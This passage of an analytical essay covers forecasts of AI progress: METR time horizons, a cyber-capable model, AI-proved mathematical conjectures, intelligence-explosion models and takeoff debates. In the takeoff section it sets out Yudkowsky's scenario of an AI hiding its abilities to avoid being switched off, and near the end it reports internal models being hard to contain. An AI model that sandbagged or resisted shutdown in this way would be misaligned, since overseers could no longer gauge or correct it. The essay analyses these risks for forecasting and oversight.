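The long-run trend was too slow by a factor of almost four. A forecast that gave more weight to the most recent models would have been much more accurate, but in March 2025 it was hard to tell a faster trend from a few results that were high by chance.

Cotra's forecasts show how easily a forecaster can read too much into one new result. In January the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised that to 24, with a plausible range of 15 to 40. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too low. But the 95 per cent interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November the first forecast looked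 better than the revision, though the comparison isn't exact, since METR had changed the tasks and the year was not quite over.

The pace of growth is more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But if METR's estimates of human times were all too high or too low by the typical difference between people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would move the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

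It is also unclear how far these results apply to ordinary work. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in the OpenAI data and 41 times as long as those in the Google data.

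If real work were improving as fast as METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly than that between June and October, so the delay may be longer. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a particular job needs a trend measured on that job.

### Why ten years is the wrong yardstick for AI

The survey's ten-year minimum for a jump was already very demanding for laser intensity, and METR's time horizons grow faster still. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ten years contain

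120 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 33 doublings

and 2 multiplied by itself 33 times is roughly ten billion. A model ten years ahead of METR's trend would have to go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take about 150 million years of full-time human work. No such task exists, so METR could never record a jump of that size.

For explosives before 1945, by contrast, ten years of progress was an improvement of only 1.4 per cent. A gain that small would be barely noticeable, but it would be classed as a moderate discontinuity, the same label as an impossible gain in the other field.

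A lead of months can matter a great deal at AI's current pace. At METR's doubling time, seven months of progress is

2^(7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.8

or nearly a fourfold gain. For a fast-moving field, it is more informative to give the size of a jump as a multiple and compare it with the usual scatter around the trend. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI says very little about whether the next model will surprise people.

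### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to everyone, because it was unusually good at attacking software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about exploiting known flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend line since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

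The fourfold figure is only an illustration for Mythos Preview, because METR's trend and Epoch's index measure different things. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a British government estimate that AI hacking ability doubles every four months, down from eight. At that rate, it would multiply by about 3.4 in seven months.

The advance was easy to miss at first because several tests were too easy for both models to show much difference between them, and some early comparisons used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Harder tests then showed a clear difference. In one simulated attack on a network, the released version completed every step in three out of ten attempts, while no other model had completed it once. An all-or-nothing test can exaggerate a gain, but a complete break-in is also what matters to an attacker.

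The evidence for a jump is weaker for finding unknown flaws, which is a separate skill. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people may have searched much harder. Part of the apparent jump in technology may therefore have come from higher spending, as with the *Great Eastern*. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

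The UK AISI, a government institute that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises. Someone who followed these tests could have expected a model like this one within about a year, though probably not in April. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, noted in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph does not rule out a huge jump in practical impact.

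### Broad measures of ability have speeded up

One strong model may be an outlier, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether AI as a whole has moved to a faster trend. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tests each curve with hindcasts, mainly over six months.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: a broad index of many tests, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. METR had found in March 2025 that a steady exponential fitted its data since 2019 much better than a hyperbola did, but within about a year progress was faster than that exponential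 predicted.

In the historical survey, too, a change in growth rate usually came with a jump. But Epoch AI couldn't determine the shape of the new trend, since several accelerating curves predicted the data about as well. One was a hyperbola, like the warship curve.

The pace of progress did not change on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems. This measure gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has just a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress may have been much steadier in other areas.

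A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying data that included unreleased models. METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own help with research caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

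The public trend may also be bending. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's broad index, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year. That would count as a change in growth rate in the survey, not a jump.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the pace of AI progress may not stay at double. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement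 with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. After allowing for some uncertainty and for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimated that it would take about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

If better models speed up research further, growth could keep accelerating, and Cotra thought a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. That conclusion is much less certain than the measured doubling, because it depends on how much researchers' work matters compared with computing, and because the public cannot examine METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

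### The mathematical problems of 2026

Mathematics is a cleaner test of forecasts than most fields, because a famous problem is either solved or unsolved and mathematicians chose the problems long before AI could attempt them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to check but that brute force was unlikely to have found it.

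In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a foundation offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November a start-up's AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an important open question about quantum computers, as Scott Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

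Experts had expected this to happen much later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, or by about 2050, but it took less than three years.

Earlier forecasts about mathematics were wrong in the same direction. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on a set of competition problems. The best score was then about 7 per cent, and the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reported a score of 50.3 per cent, a level they had expected only in 2025. But the same forecasters overestimated progress on a test of how well image recognition resists deliberate tampering.

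Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AI progress in mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky had given it at least 16 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025, which neither had thought likely. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky's forecast, though one event cannot settle which probability was better.

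Benchmark trends did give a general warning. Progress on Epoch AI's mathematics index had clearly sped up by April 2026, a month before the Erdős result. But unlike Fermi's pile or the Atlantic flight, the index had no known threshold, so nobody knew what score on exam-style problems would mean that an AI could solve Navier–Stokes.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, had explained why such forecasts tend to fail. Extending a trend works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but for tasks it cannot do at all, past results are all zero and there is no trend to extend. Erdil pointed to a 2016 table of what AI could do, which mentioned neither programming nor mathematics, and recommended asking how hard a task is intrinsically and how much training data exists for it. Erdil therefore expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than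 many economists assumed, since humans are not especially efficient at it. This expectation was right in direction, but it did not predict when AI would prove any particular theorem.

Many attempts can make the threshold sharper. For example, if a computer checks each of 10,000 independent attempts at a proof, a single success is enough.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 10,000 does |
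|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain |

OpenAI's agents worked together, so the real odds were different. But the example shows how a model that almost always fails can still solve a problem once someone pays for enough attempts. A few dozen tests of the same model would have shown only failures.

The best specific warning of the Navier–Stokes proof was the Erdős result, which showed four months earlier that a model could settle a well-known open problem. Readers of Bednorz and Müller's first paper had about the same amount of warning before the 93 K superconductor. A few specialists may have had a better warning of the proof from unpublished work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, told Live Science that OpenAI took up their method after hearing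 about their work. OpenAI denies having seen it.

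## How much notice an AI threshold might give

The mathematical proofs of 2026 changed little outside mathematics, but the debate about AI is mostly about a larger threshold. According to the threshold hypothesis, AI's measured abilities improve smoothly until they reach some level, after which either its effects on the world or the pace of its progress changes abruptly. The most discussed level is the point at which AI can run AI research without human help.

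A change of pace would be a change in growth rate and would not require a jump in ability. A change in effects might not appear in test scores.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argued that disagreement about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) would transform society is really about the history and future of technological change. Much of the dispute does consist of rival historical examples. But researchers can measure some of the quantities involved and test several of the arguments against past jumps.

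### If AI takes over AI research

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a simple model of this threshold in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The model starts with a fixed stock of computers that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. Each later doubling needs more papers, because the easiest ideas are found first. The table shows what happens if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, and if it needs only 1.5 times as many.

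| Doubling | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (growing by half) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling needs m times as many papers as the one before, it takes m/2 times as long, because twice as many researchers are at work. Progress slows down if m is above 2 and speeds up if m is below 2. In the second case above, m is 1.5 and the doublings add up to

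2 ÷ (1 − 1.5/2) = 8 months

after which the model gives infinite progress. Physical limits would stop it well before then, so this date is as meaningless as 1869 was for warships. The dividing line at m = 2 is more useful.

Forethought expresses the same threshold using r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The two measures are related by m = 2^(1/r), so progress accelerates if r is above 1. For image recognition, Epoch AI had estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8 each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the last, and at 2.4 it would take 33 per cent less time, so the range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. Fermi's chain reaction also depended on a number passing 1, but his group could measure it precisely enough to tell 0.87 from 1.07. The estimate of r is also based on the computing needed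 to train image programs, not on AI systems doing research.

Two obstacles could hold progress back even if r is high. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run, and training each new model can take months. Forethought expected both to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, since better software also means that experiments and training need less computation.

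Even in the slow case, progress would be fast at first. If software is getting twice as good every month when AI takes over the research, and r is 0.7, progress then slows, but the software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. Ordinary improvements in software are enough for all of this, without a jump in ability, if they feed back into research.

### Would a weaker version come first?

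Christiano has argued that the world would see very powerful AI coming. The argument, which Christiano set out in 2018, has three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build, so someone can build it earlier.
2. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be nearly as useful.
3. Because it would be so useful, someone would pay to build it as soon as they could.

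It follows that weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time extremely powerful AI arrives. Christiano turned this into a prediction that the world economy will double in size over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be obvious because the economy usually grows about 3 per cent a year, doubling every 25 years. But Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of a faster transition, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

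Christiano thought this argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The Atlantic cases are also exceptions, at least on their headline metrics, and they show that the second premise is the weakest. Engineers did build shorter cables and shorter-range aeroplanes first, as the first premise implies. But the second premise fails wherever a task has to be finished to be worth anything. For example, a cable that ends 200 miles short of Newfoundland carries no messages to America.

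Yudkowsky also objected to the second premise. He argued that some precursor will always have had most of the technology, but it need not have had most of the effect or been noticed. No cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

The same article illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal reports progress on some benchmark in the year the AI's IQ goes from 5 to 15. A little over two years later, at the same growth rate, it goes from 66 to 200 in a year, and everything in society changes.

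Yudkowsky gave two further reasons why the economy might show no warning. Regulation can keep a useful product off the market for years, so AI might become dangerous before most people can buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide what it can do. If its abilities doubled every six months, and it judged that it needed four times its present ability to defeat any attempt to switch it off, it would do best to seem weaker than it was for a year. Observers would then see a plateau just before the jump. Governments hid the atomic bomb and the Paris Gun, but none of the technologies in the historical cases could itself mislead the people testing it.

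Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about human evolution. Chimpanzee brains have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkey brains, and human brains have about four times as many as chimpanzee brains. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to science and spaceships. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a modest change in a mind can enormously increase its abilities. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains were still easy to make, whereas AI companies would make any easy improvement at once.

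The historical survey somewhat supports Christiano's reply, since jumps were much rarer in measures of how well a product did its job than in measures of its other features. But many of the jumps in other features were in the size of ships and buildings, which have little in common with minds.

### From partial to full automation

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI research, arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that people will see research speed up. Yudkowsky answered that feedback does not always build up so gradually, since a reactor behaves very differently at k = 0.999 and k = 1.001.

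A simple formula shows how both could be partly right. Suppose AI does a share s of the work of research in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

This is the formula for a pile below its threshold, with s in place of k. Automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90 per cent makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99 per cent makes it 100 times as fast. This gives some warning, as Christiano expected, but most of the speedup comes at the very end. If automating the last tenth of the work takes five years, everyone can prepare, but if it takes a month, almost nobody can.

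The formula ignores the substantial limits on computing power. Still, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, which looks like the intermediate stage Christiano predicted. The estimate doesn't show how long that stage will last.

### An imagined debate about explosives

A dialogue on the forum LessWrong sets the dispute in the late nineteenth century, with two researchers disagreeing about whether explosives will ever become vastly more powerful. The gradualist argues that black powder and dynamite already exist and many people are working on improvements, so more small steps are likely to follow.

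The catastrophist points to the Sun. Lord Kelvin had calculated that gravity could have kept it shining for only some millions of years, and the Earth seemed to be much older. So the Sun must have an undiscovered source of energy, and it would be a strange coincidence if that source turned out to be about as strong as dynamite when someone learns to use it.

A rough calculation suggests that someone can forecast at least the size of a jump from proof that something is possible, without any trend. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts for each kilogram of its mass. If it had shone at that rate for 300 million years, each kilogram would have released about 400,000 times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT.

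But the catastrophist could not have learned from the calculation whether the Sun's energy could be released all at once, or when that might happen. Nothing about the Sun suggested a sudden release, since a resting human body gives off thousands of times more heat per kilogram than the Sun does. The first bomb was still about 75 years away. One reader objected that the same style of argument would have predicted personal jetpacks and routine trips to Mars.

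For AI, the human brain is comparable to the Sun because it proves that general intelligence is possible. The comparison is weaker in one important way, because Kelvin's calculation ruled out the known explanation for sunlight, while no similar calculation shows that human intelligence is more than a scaled-up version of what other animals, or present AI systems, already have.

### How likely is a jump in AI?

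AI Impacts started from the low rate of jumps in technology generally and asked whether AI was likely to be an exception. It found none of the arguments for an exception compelling, but considered the question open. The table lists five of these arguments.

| Argument for an exception | Reply | What would strengthen the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Humans achieve far more than chimpanzees with similar brains | Evolution was not selecting for what humans do best, and sharing knowledge may explain much of the difference | Evidence that individual intelligence explains human success and that evolution had been selecting for it |
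| Better AI helps to build better AI | Feedback loops are common but rarely come to dominate | Evidence of an unusually fast and lasting loop |
| Intelligence may depend on one simple idea | People have discovered many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions cause jumps |
| A company can copy a finished AI onto many computers at once | The copies replace software that was only slightly worse | A large jump from some other cause, which copying would then amplify |
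| The first AGI may already be powerful | An important new ability would also show up as a jump in some broader, older metric | Evidence that valuable technologies tend to start out powerful |

Korzekwa's finding that first versions are usually poor counts against the last argument. AI Impacts also discussed the idea that an AI must match people at every part of a job before it can replace them. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. The reply was that people can usually hand over one part of a job at a time, as drivers did when they let computers navigate.

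AI Impacts last updated this assessment in 2020, and the argument about feedback has since become stronger. METR estimates that AI's own help caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. This is the kind of evidence AI Impacts had asked for, but it covers one company over a short period.

Sempere went from a general rate to a number for AI. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere began with a 10 per cent chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump and raised this to about 30 per cent for AI, with a chance of perhaps 2 per cent a year if AI is prone to jumps. Over ten years that gives

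0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 5.5%

Sempere said the adjustment was not principled and might change a lot with more thought. It is also unclear what would count as a jump, since one worth a century of progress is impossible at AI's current pace. The estimate is best read as a guess that AI is about three times as likely as other technologies to break sharply from its past trend. Christiano's one-in-three chance looks similar but is about economic growth, so neither figure is evidence for the other.

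A commenter on Sempere's essay thought the question of continuity was nearly useless, because a smooth graph drawn years later helps nobody if the few researchers who watched the number rise didn't understand its importance. The commenter wanted to ask instead whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond, and gave the example of large ships as they appeared to the Aztecs. This is close to lead time, which also depends on the observer.

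### Slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI would have sudden effects on reaching any particular level of ability. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they called nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. A successful nuclear test was unmistakable, and the bomb affected the war within weeks. They expected AGI to be harder to recognise and slower to have an effect. People already disagreed about whether OpenAI's o3 model qualified as AGI. Companies also still had to build products, train staff and reorganise work before AI could change the economy, and electricity and computers had taken decades to spread.

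Narayanan made a related argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra published in Asterisk. He argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. Cotra asked whether better AI might apply lessons from areas where data are easy to collect to areas where they are not, which would remove much of the delay.

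Past jumps partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Practical use often came years after the jump in record performance, as with passenger flights across the Atlantic, and this delay gave people extra time to adapt.

The argument is much weaker for AI research. An AI company that uses its own model to build the next one needs no outside customers or new industry, and its staff already know the work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, even if AI can improve itself. But a model that runs a company's research is already deployed where it could most affect the pace of progress.

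They accepted that they might be wrong about self-improvement and that it could make some effects sudden, so they wanted early-warning systems for it. Forethought, which took the possibility of an intelligence explosion much more seriously, also recommended monitoring companies' research and their most powerful internal models.

### From a trend to a date

If a measured ability doubles every T months and the threshold is F times the present level, the notice is

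notice = T × log₂(F)

where log₂(F) is the number of doublings needed. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, and the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to run research unaided, so the table tries three. The last column assumes that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Threshold, in working time | F | Doublings | Notice at a steady pace | Notice if doublings get faster |
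|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 | 2.6 | 9 months | 9 months |
| One year | 74 | 6.2 | 22 months | 17 months |
| Ten years | 740 | 9.5 | 34 months | 23 months |

The threshold matters more than the exact pace. If F is uncertain by a factor of 100, the date is uncertain by

3.6 × log₂(100) ≈ 24 months

whatever the middle estimate is. A slower trend would give more notice but a vaguer date. With a doubling time of two years, the same uncertainty about F would spread the date over 13 years.

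If real research lags behind METR's tasks as far as Naam's comparison suggests, the notice would be about a year and a half longer. But that gap would also make METR's horizon an imperfect measure to watch. Full automation may depend on something other than the ability to do long tasks. An AI could have a ten-year horizon on programming tasks and still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment.

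The threshold was easy to locate for Fermi's pile and the Atlantic flight. With AI, researchers can measure recent growth fairly well, but no theory gives the location of the threshold, or even shows that there is a single one.

### Which warnings AI has, and who can see them

All the main kinds of historical warning have some counterpart in AI.

| Kind of warning | Historical example | Counterpart in AI | Who can see it |
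|---|---|---|---|
| Bend in the headline metric | Warships before the *Great Eastern* | Faster growth in benchmark scores | The public, for released models |
| Enabling trend near a threshold | The multiplication factor in Fermi's piles | Share of AI research that AI does | AI companies and any evaluators they let in |
| Spending and construction | The George Washington Bridge | Spending on chips and data centres | Mostly the public |
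| Weak demonstration | The 35 K superconductor | AI that completes parts of a research project | Whoever runs the test, then the public if they publish |

Benchmarks have already bent upwards. They are good evidence that progress has sped up, but they cannot show how close a threshold is.

Spending shows how hard companies are trying, and it also limits how far ahead a secret project could get. Another commenter on Sempere's essay, writing when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, considered a hidden government project that had spent $1 trillion. At the rate AI computing was then growing, such a project would have been just under four years ahead of the trend. That is too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity, but a four-year lead in AI would be enormous in practice.

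Weak demonstrations may be the most useful public sign. As of November 2026, models had not designed evaluations that METR's staff found useful. If they began to, outsiders would learn more about research automation from that than from another doubling on automatically scored tasks.

The share of research that AI does is the closest thing to Fermi's k, and outsiders can hardly see it. Even METR's public report on Anthropic lacks most of the best evidence. A company could publish a monthly estimate of how much AI speeds up its research without revealing how its models work. A single estimate would mean little, because employees are poor judges of their own speed, but a series measured the same way each time could show a bend in the trend.

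### When the strongest models stay inside

Public benchmarks give less notice when companies do not release their best models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were reportedly debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

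If the best internal model is L months ahead of the best public one, an outsider's notice shrinks to

notice = T × log₂(F) − L

If companies' internal systems are six months ahead of the public graph, the nine months of notice for a threshold at one month of work shrinks to three. If the lead is longer than nine months, a company crosses the threshold internally before the public graph gives any reason to expect it. Axios did not say how long the lead is, so outsiders cannot correct for it.

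A company that holds its models back can also create a jump for everyone else. At METR's doubling time, abilities grow about tenfold in a year, so a company that improved its models steadily but released nothing for a year could raise the public record tenfold in a day, much as aeroplanes did with the Atlantic speed record. Christiano made a similar exception to the argument for gradual change, and thought an abrupt change was very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up research and then one day began to.

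The obvious remedy is to show the models to someone outside the company. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. But access tied to a release date gives no notice of a model that the company never plans to release. OpenAI's rules, set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, require a model to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The first review comes at the right point for a threshold in AI research, but OpenAI carries it out itself.

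### Waiting periods and historical lead times

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule for this threshold. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies.

The table compares that wait with some of the earlier lead times and delays. The last column shows how much METR's time horizon would grow over the same period if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

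| Period | Length | Growth in AI time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity test to Hiroshima | 3 weeks | 1.1 times |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 2 to 3 months | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Public news of the 35 K superconductor to the 93 K one | 2 to 3 months | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Fermi's visit to the Navy to the all-out bomb project | 2 years 9 months | More than 500 times |

Sixty to ninety days is very short notice by historical standards. Apart from the superconductor, the public signs of past jumps mostly came years ahead. The US government was slow to act on fission even with years of notice.

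A lead time helps only if someone recognises an early sign, but a waiting period starts when a much stronger model already exists, so testers can examine it and do not have to guess where the threshold is. Two or three months may be enough to run prepared tests and stop a particular model from going further, though not to design the tests, pass a law or negotiate with another country.

If reaching the threshold takes three more generations of much stronger models, three waits would together delay it by six to nine months, provided that every leading company observed them and nobody disguised a large improvement as several small ones.
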